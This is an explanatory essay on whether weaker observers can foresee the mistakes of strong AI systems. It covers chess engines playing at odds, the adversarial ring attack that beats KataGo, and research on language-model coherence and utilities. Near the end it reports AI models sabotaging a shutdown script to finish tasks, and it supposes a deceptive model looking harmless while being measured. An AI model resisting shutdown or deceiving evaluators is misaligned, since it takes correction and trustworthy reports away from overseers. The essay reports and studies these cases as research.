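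In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal describes playing Stockfish 14 at various odds. The blogger's estimated FIDE rating is about 1100 and the engine's is about 3549, so with equal material the Elo formula gives titotal about one chance in 1.3 million.

The table compares titotal's results with two sets of piece values. The first is the set beginners learn. The second comes from *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), in which the team behind Leela Chess Zero, another strong engine, estimates what each piece is worth at the start of a game. The figure for two bishops is double the team's figure for one bishop.

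| Stockfish plays without | Usual value | Leela team's value | titotal's results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 9 | 8 | 9 wins in 10 games |
| Two bishops | 6 | 7 | 2 wins in 4 games |
| Rook | 5 | 4 | 1 win and 1 draw in about 50 games |
| Knight | 3 | 3 | Lost every game |

By the usual piece values, removing one of Stockfish's rooks should have helped titotal nearly as much as removing both bishops, but it helped far less. A rook sits in the corner until late in the game, so at first titotal was in effect playing Stockfish on equal terms. By the time the extra rook came into play, the engine had usually won back most of the difference. The Leela team similarly says that the usual values suit endgames and not the starting position. Its figures come from games with a different engine and much stronger opponents, but they also show a wide gap between the rook and the two bishops. titotal's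 samples are small, though, and two wins in four games would be unsurprising for any true win rate between about 7% and 93%.

With an extra queen, titotal played safely and traded pieces at every opportunity. titotal began with 39 points of material against Stockfish's 30. If the two sides trade all their bishops and knights, 27 points remain against 18, so the lead grows from 30% to 50% and Stockfish has fewer pieces to set traps with.

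A program built for odds games does much better. The Leela team has trained versions of its engine to play without a knight, a rook or a queen, and these versions had played more than a million games by December 2025. The team says that a human then needed to be nearly as strong as an International Master, with a rating of roughly 2400, to break even in blitz against the version without a queen. That is about 1,300 points above titotal's rating. Part of the difference is that blitz gives the human only a few minutes for the whole game.

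Results against grandmasters come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025), the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025), and Kaufman (2025) in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster, runs the odds programs on his home computers.

| Opponent | Leela plays without | Human's time | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Navara | Knight | Mostly blitz | 3 out of 10 |
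| Awonder Liang | Knight | Mostly blitz | 9.5 out of 14 |
| Joel Benjamin | Knight | One hour, plus 30 seconds a move | 3.5 out of 8 |
| Fabiano Caruana | Knight | Three minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 8.5 out of 9 |
| Hikaru Nakamura | Knight | Blitz | 14 out of 16 |
| Hikaru Nakamura | Rook | Three minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 9.5 out of 14 |

Leela scored 30% against Navara in March 2024 and 68% against Liang in December 2024, although the two players had almost identical ratings. Between the matches, the developers replaced Leela's general-purpose network with one trained for odds games.

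Thinking time mattered at least as much. Benjamin, with a rating of 2473 and an hour on the clock, won his match. A day later Caruana, the world number two, managed one draw in nine blitz games. Leela took a second or two per move in both. At the Jerusalem event in November 2025, Leela played 31 slow games without a rook against players with an average rating of 2166. It won 18, drew 8 and lost 5, which corresponds to a rating of 2321. With the same handicap, its rating in blitz against grandmasters from the world's top 50 was 2909. By this rough measure, the extra time was worth nearly 600 points to the humans. Even with that time, nobody in Jerusalem won with an accuracy score below 97%, as measured by Stockfish, and some players lost with 90% or more.

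How many rating points a piece is worth depends on how strong the players are. Kaufman, quoted by titotal, estimates that a knight is worth about 1,000 points when the weaker player is near International Master level, about 600 when a player rated 2400 faces one rated 1800, and perhaps 50 between average eight-year-olds, who give away pieces all the time.

### Whether anyone could forecast the results

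Before the Benjamin match, Kaufman (2024), in the same thread, called the result hard to predict. He thought Leela would probably win at a faster speed, but with this much time, "who knows?" The final scores were one point apart. Nakamura had expected the missing rook to matter more than the missing knight had, and the score surprised him. Both men are among the best-informed observers one could find, and both knew exactly what the engine was trying to do.

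Knowing the engine's goal therefore isn't enough once the weaker side has a head start. A forecaster also needs results from similar games, and these can be misleading because of how people collect them. Gillen (2025), in *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, plotted results for 14 handicaps against the ratings of Leela's opponents on Lichess, a free chess site. Gillen suspects that the data overstate Leela's strength, because people who start winning tend to stop or choose a harder handicap, while people who keep losing find it interesting and carry on. Many also copy Leela's fast play. Gillen guessed that the ratings needed to break even were a couple of hundred points too high. In one graph, a single user with more than a thousand games produced a visible spike. The Jerusalem event offered prize money and ruled out cheating, so its 31 games may be better evidence than many thousands of casual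 ones.

A single rating also hides that Leela did better in Jerusalem, relative to expectations, against stronger opponents. Its performance rating was 2321 overall but 2417 against titled players. The team attributes this to the program treating its opponent as strong enough to score 50% at the given odds. If the opening goes badly, the program therefore rates a draw as a good result and allows one by repeating moves. Strong players turn the draw down and often lose, while weaker players accept it, although Leela would probably have beaten them.

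This is a predictable error in a very strong player, and noticing it doesn't take great skill. The same habit is sound against a grandmaster. In another contest, Leela gave up its queen for one of the opponent's knights. *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026) reports that participants in that contest also found it fairly easy to draw by repetition.

Practice helps people too. The queen-for-knight contest offered $300 to the first strong titled player to achieve a winning score over 30 games. Grandmaster Jeffery Xiong won it after several days, 20 points to 14, despite a losing record on the first day. He credited the many one-minute games he had already played against the program when it started without its queen. A reader of Gillen's post, whose blitz rating was about 2470, needed about 70 games to get above 50% at queen odds.

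Another reader, who had played perhaps 15 games of chess in their life, faced Leela, which started without its bishops and knights. The reader won on the ninth or tenth try. By the endgame, Leela had so few possible moves that the reader could check each one for danger. The game was then small enough for a beginner to work through, as anyone can with noughts and crosses.

### When the observer is the stronger player

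Stockfish, like Shannon's design, chooses moves as if the opponent will find the best reply. This is a poor forecast of how titotal plays. Suppose a trap wins if the opponent misses the one good reply and loses otherwise, while a quiet move has a 10% chance of a draw and no chance of a win. If a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5, the quiet move is worth 0.05. The trap is worth 0 against perfect play, but 0.3 against someone who misses the reply 30% of the time. An engine that chooses moves as if replies will be perfect plays the quiet move and loses 90% of the time. titotal guessed that a grandmaster might do better than Stockfish here by picking traps an amateur would fall for.

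Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, measured how much the assumption weakens play. Leela played without its queen against a fixed opponent, using two kinds of search. The standard kind focuses increasingly on the opponent's best replies as it finds them. Joshi's version does this for only a limited number of steps at each of the opponent's turns, then freezes the mix of replies. It still searches Leela's own options deeply, but models the opponent as having searched only briefly.

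| Positions searched per move | Win rate, standard search | Win rate, Joshi's search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With standard search, looking further ahead eventually made Leela play worse, because the search found the refutation of every trap and Leela stopped setting them. More search kept helping when the search modelled the opponent as fallible. Joshi reports a gain of about 150 rating points against people online.

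Part of Leela's success at odds does not depend on human weakness. When a forum member suggested that its tricks would work less well on other engines, Kaufman replied that a player who is behind should avoid even trades against anybody, since trailing by 9 to 8 is better than trailing by 5 to 4. But he added that his team had tested mainly against programs trained on human games, and that Leela's advantage over normal engines was probably smaller when the opponent was a traditional engine.

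All of this is consistent with the bounded-observer argument, which applies only when the observer is weaker than the agent. A stronger observer, such as Leela, can predict mistakes that its opponents can't, so it should model those mistakes rather than treat its opponents as maximisers.

Adding random noise to a maximiser is the easiest way to allow for mistakes. In the model that MacDermott and colleagues fitted to their mouse, the chance of choosing an option depends only on how good it is. Such a model gives the same error rate in any two positions whose moves have the same values, even if the best move is an obvious recapture in one and a quiet defensive move that helps only five turns later in the other. But the economists Yuval Salant and Jörg Spenkuch studied hundreds of millions of human chess moves and found that players miss the best move more often when it is complex.

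A network can learn such patterns directly. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) trained a network with Leela's design on human games from Lichess instead of games against itself. The players ranged from complete amateurs to Magnus Carlsen, the world champion at the time. The fastest games were left out because players in them often care more about the clock than the quality of their moves. The resulting program, Maia, predicts human moves better than ordinary engines do. Kaufman has found that giving odds to a program of this kind is much like giving odds to a human of the same strength, which suggests that these programs reproduce many of the mistakes that decide games.

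Researchers who study human mistakes in chess identify them with engines far stronger than the players. A club player watching Stockfish has no such help. They could build a model that imitates its moves, but they could not tell which of those moves were errors.

### A blind spot in a superhuman Go program

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download, learned mainly by playing against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo.

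The adversary could query KataGo's network for its move in any position, but could not inspect its internals. It learned only from its own turns in games against fixed copies of KataGo, first weak versions and then stronger ones. The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead. This worked only when KataGo used little or no search. Wang and colleagues wrote a rule to prevent this and trained another adversary against the repaired program.

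The second adversary exploits a more serious weakness. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%, often until one move before the capture. When KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which makes it much stronger than any human, the adversary won 97% of 1,000 games. With 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a powerful home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Yet the adversary plays Go badly enough that human amateurs beat it.

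This looks like a counterexample to the second step of the bounded-observer argument, that strong optimisation removes any damaging flaw a weaker observer could foresee. Wang and colleagues had expected self-play training to remove any easily discovered weaknesses. The flaw was easy to understand but hard to discover. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo heavily as a partner and an analysis tool since its release in 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited the flaw before them. Training their adversary took the equivalent of about 2,200 days on a single graphics processor, roughly 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

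After that, a person could use the flaw without a computer's help. A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. The expert even won after giving KataGo nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. Other people have since beaten several other leading programs in the same way. Defending against the attack is even easier, and a novice can learn to do it from a few words of explanation.

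So KataGo was efficient relative to ordinary Go players in 2021 but not in 2023, even if the program itself hadn't changed. An observer in 2021 who treated it as faultless would have made the best forecasts available to them, but would have been wrong to conclude that it had no simple flaw.

The flaw survived because KataGo trained by playing against itself. A mistake hurts KataGo's results in training only if its opponent punishes it, and the opponent was a copy with the same flaw. Situations where the flaw would have been disastrous almost never came up in training.

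### What happened when developers tried to repair it

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from positions with the ring attack under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* by training new adversaries against each. The second defence used nine rounds of training in which attacker and defender took turns to improve. The third replaced KataGo's usual type of network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently.

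| Defended program | Positions per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The two rows for the nine-round program involve different adversaries. The adversary that won 81% of games used less than 5% of the defender's computing, but it won only 4% when the defender searched 4,096 positions per move. So the defences did make attacks harder, and extra search helped.

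Only the attack in the first row uses a new idea. In it, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from taking a stone back. The others are all ring attacks. Tseng and colleagues say that people see little difference between the versions and can defend against each about equally well. The programs learned to beat the version they had trained on, usually more than 95% of the time, but didn't learn the general idea.

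An informed observer could thus have predicted that the next repair would stop the known attack and that some other ring attack would work, though not which one. Finding a working version took hundreds of days of processor time, and a human expert could then copy it. An ordinary player who knows only that KataGo probably still has a weakness of this kind will still lose to it.

The newest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024, so the tests don't show how later versions fare. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might work, because learning to defend against any one fixed attack takes little computing. In their nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them.

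### Positions that nobody can break

People noticed without any such search that chess programs can misjudge a fortress, a position in which the side with less material can hold out forever. In the simplest example, White has a king, a bishop and a pawn on the edge of the board against a lone black king. If the black king stands in the corner where the pawn would become a queen, and the bishop moves only on squares of the opposite colour to that corner, White can never drive the king out. Shannon's count gives White a lead of four points, and a program that relied on the count and a short search would report that lead for as long as the game went on. A beginner who knows this fortress can see at once that the position is a draw.

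Modern engines can look up the answer to endings this small. Fortresses with many pieces and locked pawns are harder for them, because they search particular sequences of moves to a limited depth. A person can reason that every way in is blocked, so no sequence of moves, however long, will help.

A player who wants a draw can aim for such a position. Pablo Restrepo, a forum member with a Lichess rating of 2082, replied to Kaufman's post about Nakamura with games he had played against Leela, which played without a rook. In one drawn game, he locked the pawns and then spent more than 90 of his last 103 moves shuffling his king between two neighbouring squares, while Leela moved its pieces without finding a way through. Over 14 games he drew five and lost nine, a score of 18%. Top-50 grandmasters, most of whom were presumably trying to win, scored about 25% at the same handicap.

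Fourteen games is a small sample, and Restrepo moved first in most of them. The draws also don't show that Leela missed a win, since a draw is a good result for a player who is a rook down. Leela often plays for closed positions when giving odds, because they make extra material hard to use, but they also make it hard to use extra skill. An observer who knows that a position is closed can therefore forecast a draw with some confidence, even if forecasting a win for the stronger player would be better in nearly every other position.

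### Different workings, same forecast

For most of a game, a club player can ignore how an engine works. Stockfish searches an enormous number of positions. Leela searches far fewer, and its network seems to look ahead even before the search begins. Researchers studied the network's internal activity in positions where Leela finds a single best line, and found that the squares of future moves had an unusually strong effect on its choice. A simple classifier could predict the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal activity with 92% accuracy.

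Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, went further and trained networks to play chess without search. They used Stockfish to annotate 10 million games, which produced 15 billion data points, and trained networks with up to 270 million parameters to reproduce its judgements. They chose chess because memorising positions doesn't work even at this scale.

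These three designs work very differently, but a club player would use the same model for all of them. Their workings become relevant when the observer wants to know where that model will fail, and even then the design of the network may not explain the failure. The vision transformer had the same weakness as KataGo, so Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is self-play, which both programs used in training. An observer has less reason to expect a network trained on Stockfish's evaluations to be vulnerable to a chess equivalent of the ring attack, and more reason to expect it to misevaluate the same fortresses as Stockfish.

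## Whether more capable AI models behave more like maximisers

Developers train chess and Go programs to win. They train a language model on large amounts of text and then on many tasks, so it is less clear what the model maximises, if anything. If the bounded-observer argument is right, more capable language models will make fewer mistakes that worsen their results and that a weaker observer can foresee. Inconsistencies that don't worsen results, or that nobody could foresee, may remain.

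### A survey of intelligence and coherence

The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed almost the opposite, a "hot mess" theory in which greater intelligence usually comes with less coherent behaviour. People seem to be the cleverest creatures on Earth, yet they pursue conflicting goals and often sabotage themselves.

To test the idea, four volunteers listed 60 entities: machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five people then ranked the whole list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by coherence. All of them had PhDs or were working towards one, and most had research experience in both neuroscience and machine learning. None knew the hypothesis. Among living creatures, organisations and machine-learning models alike, entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence.

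Sohl-Dickstein calls this a pilot experiment because it collects the opinions of a few people with similar backgrounds. The raters mostly agreed about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence, perhaps because the instructions combined three questions: how well a single fixed utility function explains the entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour fits a self-consistent set of goals, and how far the entity avoids undermining itself. A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a forum post about later work, noted that the first question favours anything with a simple goal, so a thermostat would be rated more coherent than Google. Asking about self-undermining behaviour would instead identify as incoherent someone who repeatedly makes and abandons the same commitment. The bounded-observer argument concerns flaws of this kind, which harm the agent and become easy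 to foresee after a while. It doesn't imply that a capable agent's goals will be either simple or complex.

The raters were also bounded observers. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that crows may be as coherent as sea anemones and seem less coherent only because people understand fewer of the crows' actions. If so, people would rank smarter entities as less coherent even if coherence didn't change with intelligence.

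A less coherent agent can still be more effective overall. Sohl-Dickstein treats effectiveness as roughly an agent's total ability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. An agent that coherently applies 80% of 10 units of ability has 8 units working towards its goals, while one that applies 30% of 100 units has 30. A reply on the forum page for *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* therefore argues that powerful agents can harm weaker ones without planning more coherently than they do. In *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Jakub thinks it is more useful to ask how much influence a system has on its surroundings.

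### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Hägele and colleagues, who include Sohl-Dickstein, replaced opinions with measurements. They gave AI models the same task at least 30 times and split the error into two parts. Bias is the error in the model's average behaviour, and variance is the scatter around that average:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance},\qquad \text{error-incoherence}=\frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{error}_i}$$

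The sums run over the questions or tasks. An error-incoherence of 0 means the model makes the same mistakes every time, and 1 means none of its errors are systematic.

The arithmetic is simplest for programming tasks, where a piece of code either passes a test (scored 1) or fails it (scored 0). If the model's code passes a given test in a fraction *p* of its attempts, then

$$\underbrace{1-p}_{\text{error}}=\underbrace{(1-p)^2}_{\text{bias}^2}+\underbrace{p(1-p)}_{\text{variance}}$$

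A model that passes in 24 of 30 attempts has an error of 0.2, of which 0.04 is bias and 0.16 is variance. Its error-incoherence is 0.8, which is also its chance of passing if rerun after a failure.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included programming, GPQA (difficult science questions), MMLU (general knowledge) and questions about safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the split based on logarithms of probabilities.

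| What changes | Share of error due to variance |
|---|---|
| The model reasons for longer or takes more actions | Rises for every task and leading model |
| The user sets a larger reasoning budget | Falls slightly, except for Sonnet 4 |
| The model is larger and the questions are easy | Falls |
| The model is larger and the questions are the hardest | Stays level or rises, with noisy results |
| Several answers are averaged | Falls |

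Models reason for longer on harder questions, so difficulty alone might explain the first result. To check, Hägele and colleagues split the answers to each GPQA question at the median length of reasoning. The longer half had a much larger share of variance, although its accuracy was similar. They found the same pattern in programming when they split attempts by number of actions.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Each network learned to predict the program's next step, then took 2,048 steps of its own from each of 4,096 starting points. As network size increased, bias shrank much faster than variance. They conclude that larger networks learn to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learn to reach it reliably.

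The forum critic objects that the smallest networks missed the target because they couldn't follow the path, not because they were aiming elsewhere, so we can't infer anything about wrong goals from their bias. The variance is also hard to read as unpredictability, because the networks always chose their most likely output, so each starting point led to exactly one path. The variance is a spread across starting points, and an observer who had seen a network miss from one starting point could predict the same miss next time.

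### What variance means for an observer

If a model's errors come mostly from variance, an observer who knows only the question can't predict the direction of the next error. This fits the idea that a strong agent has no errors a weaker observer can predict. Hägele and colleagues conclude instead that a model whose failures vary from one attempt to the next isn't consistently pursuing a wrong goal. They expect some future AI failures to resemble industrial accidents. In their example, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

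These two readings are compatible, because an agent can lack a consistent goal and still make errors in no particular direction. Someone who answers an exam by rolling dice does both. But an observer who knows the subject can easily choose better answers, so unpredictable errors don't make an agent efficient.

An observer who can't answer the questions may still be able to improve on a high-variance model by running it several times and averaging its answers. When Hägele and colleagues did this with o4-mini on GPQA, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, as theory predicts, and bias stayed the same. If variance starts out at four times the bias term, averaging 16 answers reduces its share of the error from 80% to 20%. A single answer from such a model is therefore not efficient relative to anyone who can ask 16 times. Averaging is often impossible for an agent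 acting in the world, because it usually can't undo an action and try again.

Some of the variance may also be predictable. In the multiple-choice tests, the 30 attempts used ten different sets of example questions. If one set reliably caused wrong answers, the measure would count them as variance, even though someone who had seen the examples could predict the errors.

### Whether the measure rises because models improve

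In the forum post, the critic argues that error-incoherence has little to do with what people normally mean by incoherence. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a squared bias of 0.000001 would score almost 1 while making hardly any errors, and a model that always gave the same wrong answer would score 0. The critic also argues that Hägele and colleagues emphasised the few cases in which larger models scored higher. In the Gemma 3 family, for example, the score fell with size on four of five groups of MMLU questions.

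In a reply, the research team accepted that the word "coherence" had confused readers and that some of the writing overstated what the results imply, especially for superintelligence. The team planned revisions, and its summary now uses the term "error incoherence". Another commenter defended part of the original reasoning, arguing that if training produced a very capable model with the wrong aim, the model should fail in consistent ways, so mostly inconsistent failures are at least weak evidence that training did not produce such a model.

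Commenters also pointed out that a maximiser may have good reason to vary its behaviour. For instance, the only strategy in rock-paper-scissors that no opponent can exploit is to choose among the three options at random, with equal probability.

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, found a more technical problem. In the multiple-choice tests that compared model sizes, each answer was a single letter, and the calculation treated the most common letter as almost the whole of the model's average behaviour. As a result,

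$$\text{error-incoherence}\approx\frac{\text{answers that differ from the model's usual answer}}{\text{answers that are wrong}}$$

Suppose a small model gives the same wrong answer every time to each of 40 questions out of 100, and answers the other 60 correctly 70% of the time. Then 18% of its answers differ from its usual one and 58% are wrong, and dividing the first figure by the second gives an incoherence score of about 0.31. A larger model gives the same wrong answer every time to each of five questions and answers the other 95 correctly 90% of the time. Then 9.5% of its answers differ from its usual one and 14.5% are wrong, which gives a score of about 0.66. The larger model departs from its usual answer about half as often, but its incoherence score is about twice as high. The programming measure behaves similarly, since for a single test it equals the pass rate.

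Graham and colleagues recalculated the results for Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 on the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions using four other measures, including how often two answers to the same question disagree and how often a model misses a question it usually gets right. In every family, all four were lower for the largest model than for the smallest. This undermines the evidence that larger models are less consistent on hard questions. It matters less for the finding about longer reasoning, because accuracy was similar in the two halves that Hägele and colleagues compared.

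For their own test of whether models contradict themselves, they wrote 175 short questions to which a coherent agent should have a settled response, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. They asked each model every question 20 times. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then grouped the answers so that no single agent could sincerely hold answers from different groups. The 16 standard models from OpenAI and Anthropic held an average of 1.06 positions per question, by a measure that gives less weight to rare answers. Each model was fully consistent on between 71% and 94% of the questions.

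Versions of GPT-4.1 with narrow additional training did much worse. One that had learned to write insecure code gave five incompatible accounts of who it was. Graham and colleagues tried mixing ordinary examples into the training data of two models, and this restored consistency in both. Optimising a model for one narrow habit can create obvious flaws elsewhere, so an observer needs to know what the latest training rewarded as well as how capable the original model was.

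Graham and colleagues caution that a good score doesn't prove that a model is coherent. They chose questions on which contradictions would be hard to excuse, and developers probably train models to give fixed answers to many such questions.

### Whether larger models' choices fit a utility function

Another way to test the maximiser model is to ask AI models what they prefer. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, presented 23 language models with pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The model had to say which it preferred, and the researchers repeated each question with the order reversed. They then gave every outcome *x* an average utility *μ<sub>x</sub>* and a variance *σ<sub>x</sub>*². The gap between two averages, measured against the combined scatter, gives the predicted choice:

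$$d=\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}},\qquad P(x\text{ chosen over }y)=\Phi(d)$$

Φ is again the area under the standard normal curve. If *x*'s average utility is one unit higher than *y*'s and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time.

The formula predicted new choices more accurately for larger models. Circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, also became rarer. They appeared in less than 1% of the sampled triples for the largest models, compared with the 25% expected from random choices. The value that larger models placed on a gamble was also closer to the average utility of its possible outcomes. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

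An observer can foresee and exploit circular preferences, so their decline supports the bounded-observer argument. But nothing depended on the answers, so the models lost nothing by being inconsistent. A utility function can also fit a model's choices well without the model caring about the outcomes. A program that always chose whichever option came first in the alphabet would have perfectly consistent preferences. And Graham and colleagues note that when other researchers gave GPT-4o a neutral option in comparisons between the lives of people from different countries, it chose that option every time.

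In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) looked for contradictions that the original pairs would miss. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with the same 30 alternatives. Someone who prefers a forest-protection law to a new museum should still prefer the law if it protects the forest better. A coherent model should therefore never choose a better version of an outcome less often than a worse one.

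| Model | Comparisons that pass, reasoning off | Comparisons that pass, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

The 16 model configurations averaged 59.5%. When asked directly which of two versions was better, the models agreed with the intended order about 97% of the time, so they could recognise the improvements. Reasoning helped at every size of GPT-5.4, but the mid-sized model did better than the largest.

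A single small dip across the seven versions is enough to fail the test, even though the choices mostly moved in a consistent direction. But a model that always or never chose the outcome would pass without responding to the improvements. Opus 4.6's results were notably flat, so its high score may partly reflect insensitivity to the changes. Even so, the failures weaken the case that coherence simply grows with a model's size.

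### Whether stated preferences predict behaviour

Changing the task can also change a model's preferences. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn et al., 2026) collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models, asking the question either on its own or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The models mostly kept the same broad order of preference between kinds of outcome. But the rates at which they traded one outcome for another, such as lives in one region for lives in another, typically changed by a factor of about 2.5. In a related test that ranked countries, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context and the small Llama 3.1 8B was the least.

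This sensitivity can be reasonable. A model trying to write a convincing Reddit post has reason to choose differently from one writing a school essay. In that case, its goal concerns the task, and the utilities that researchers infer from its choices partly reflect the imagined author's preferences. An observer who measured those utilities by asking questions without a task, then used them to predict the model's behaviour at work, would often be wrong, even if the model served its actual goal well.

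Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested the link to behaviour more directly. They first repeated the preference measurements on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.6 Plus, and found that a utility function predicted 94% of new choices on average. They then asked the models to write essays, translations, grant proposals and reports on technical failures. In each prompt, they told the model that a sponsor would pay for a particular outcome if the work won a competition. The model had ranked that outcome either high or low.

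A maximiser that cared about the outcomes and believed the promise would try harder for the ones it preferred. But judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake favoured the work done for the preferred outcome only 51.2% of the time, which is consistent with chance. The models had room to improve, because a direct appeal to try hard produced the better piece 76.8% of the time. When the promised outcome was harmful, the models' work was better than work done without any promise only 40.5% of the time.

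The models may have doubted that the sponsor existed, though the result for harmful outcomes shows that they didn't always ignore the promises. Either way, an observer trying to predict the quality of a model's writing would have learned much more from its instructions than from its measured preferences.

### Goals and abilities in language-model agents

An agent that fails to reach its goal may lack the ability or may not be using it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore measures how fully a model uses the abilities it has shown. Suppose a model completes each of two steps 90% of the time when tested on them separately. If failures are independent, it should complete both about 81% of the time. If it completes both only 50% of the time when they are part of a larger task, it isn't fully using its abilities.

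The paper tested models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI on four main tasks and found that most weren't fully goal-directed. This shortfall is foreseeable, and an observer who measured a model's separate abilities and assumed it would use them fully would overestimate its performance.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) compared an agent's actions with the best possible ones and then changed its surroundings. The agent performed well when the changes left the task equally difficult and when it had to reach an intermediate goal first. But it did worse on harder tasks, and irrelevant objects that looked like goals affected its behaviour. Someone who knew about the effect of these objects could place a decoy and predict that the agent would sometimes respond to it, a prediction they would not get from modelling the agent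 as a maximiser.

Observers can also mistake an agent's goal. Graham and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI models told to allow a shutdown often sabotaged the shutdown script so they could finish their tasks. This looked like a desire for self-preservation. Other researchers later found that the resistance largely disappeared when the prompt made clear that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing. The models had apparently been resolving an unclear instruction, and an observer who attributed their behaviour to self-preservation would have expected them to keep resisting.

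### Where people can still check the answers

Developers have since replaced many of the models in these experiments. Hägele and colleagues did their research in summer 2025, and Graham and colleagues recalculated the error measure only for older models. Graham and colleagues also tested newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5, for contradictions, but with reasoning switched off. The newer models' low rate of contradiction therefore doesn't show whether their errors still become less consistent as they reason for longer. The finding that a utility function predicts forced choices has stronger support, because Zhou and Ackerman reproduced it on models from several developers.

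A harder problem is that measuring bias requires a known right answer. Hägele and colleagues therefore chose multiple-choice questions and programming tests. A researcher with an answer key can identify mistakes that a weaker observer couldn't foresee, so a systematic error in these experiments isn't necessarily predictable. Without a key, an observer can ask the model a question 20 times and see whether the answers agree, but this can't reveal a mistake the model makes every time.

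Researchers could test the bounded-observer argument more directly by asking people to predict which way a model will be wrong on questions those people can't answer themselves, and revealing the answers only afterwards. None of the experiments above did this. If people beat chance with weaker models but not with stronger ones, foreseeable errors would have shrunk, as the argument predicts. Forecasts of future events would suit this test, because nobody knows the answers when the predictions are made and they can be checked later.

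Such a test would still cover only questions whose answers eventually become known. Sohl-Dickstein notes that an AI coherently pursuing a slightly wrong goal might seem cooperative until that goal conflicted with people's interests. The forum critic adds that a deceptive model could look friendly, and score as incoherent, while researchers were measuring it. Its mistakes on science questions and programming tests would then be a poor guide to what it would do when nobody could check its work.
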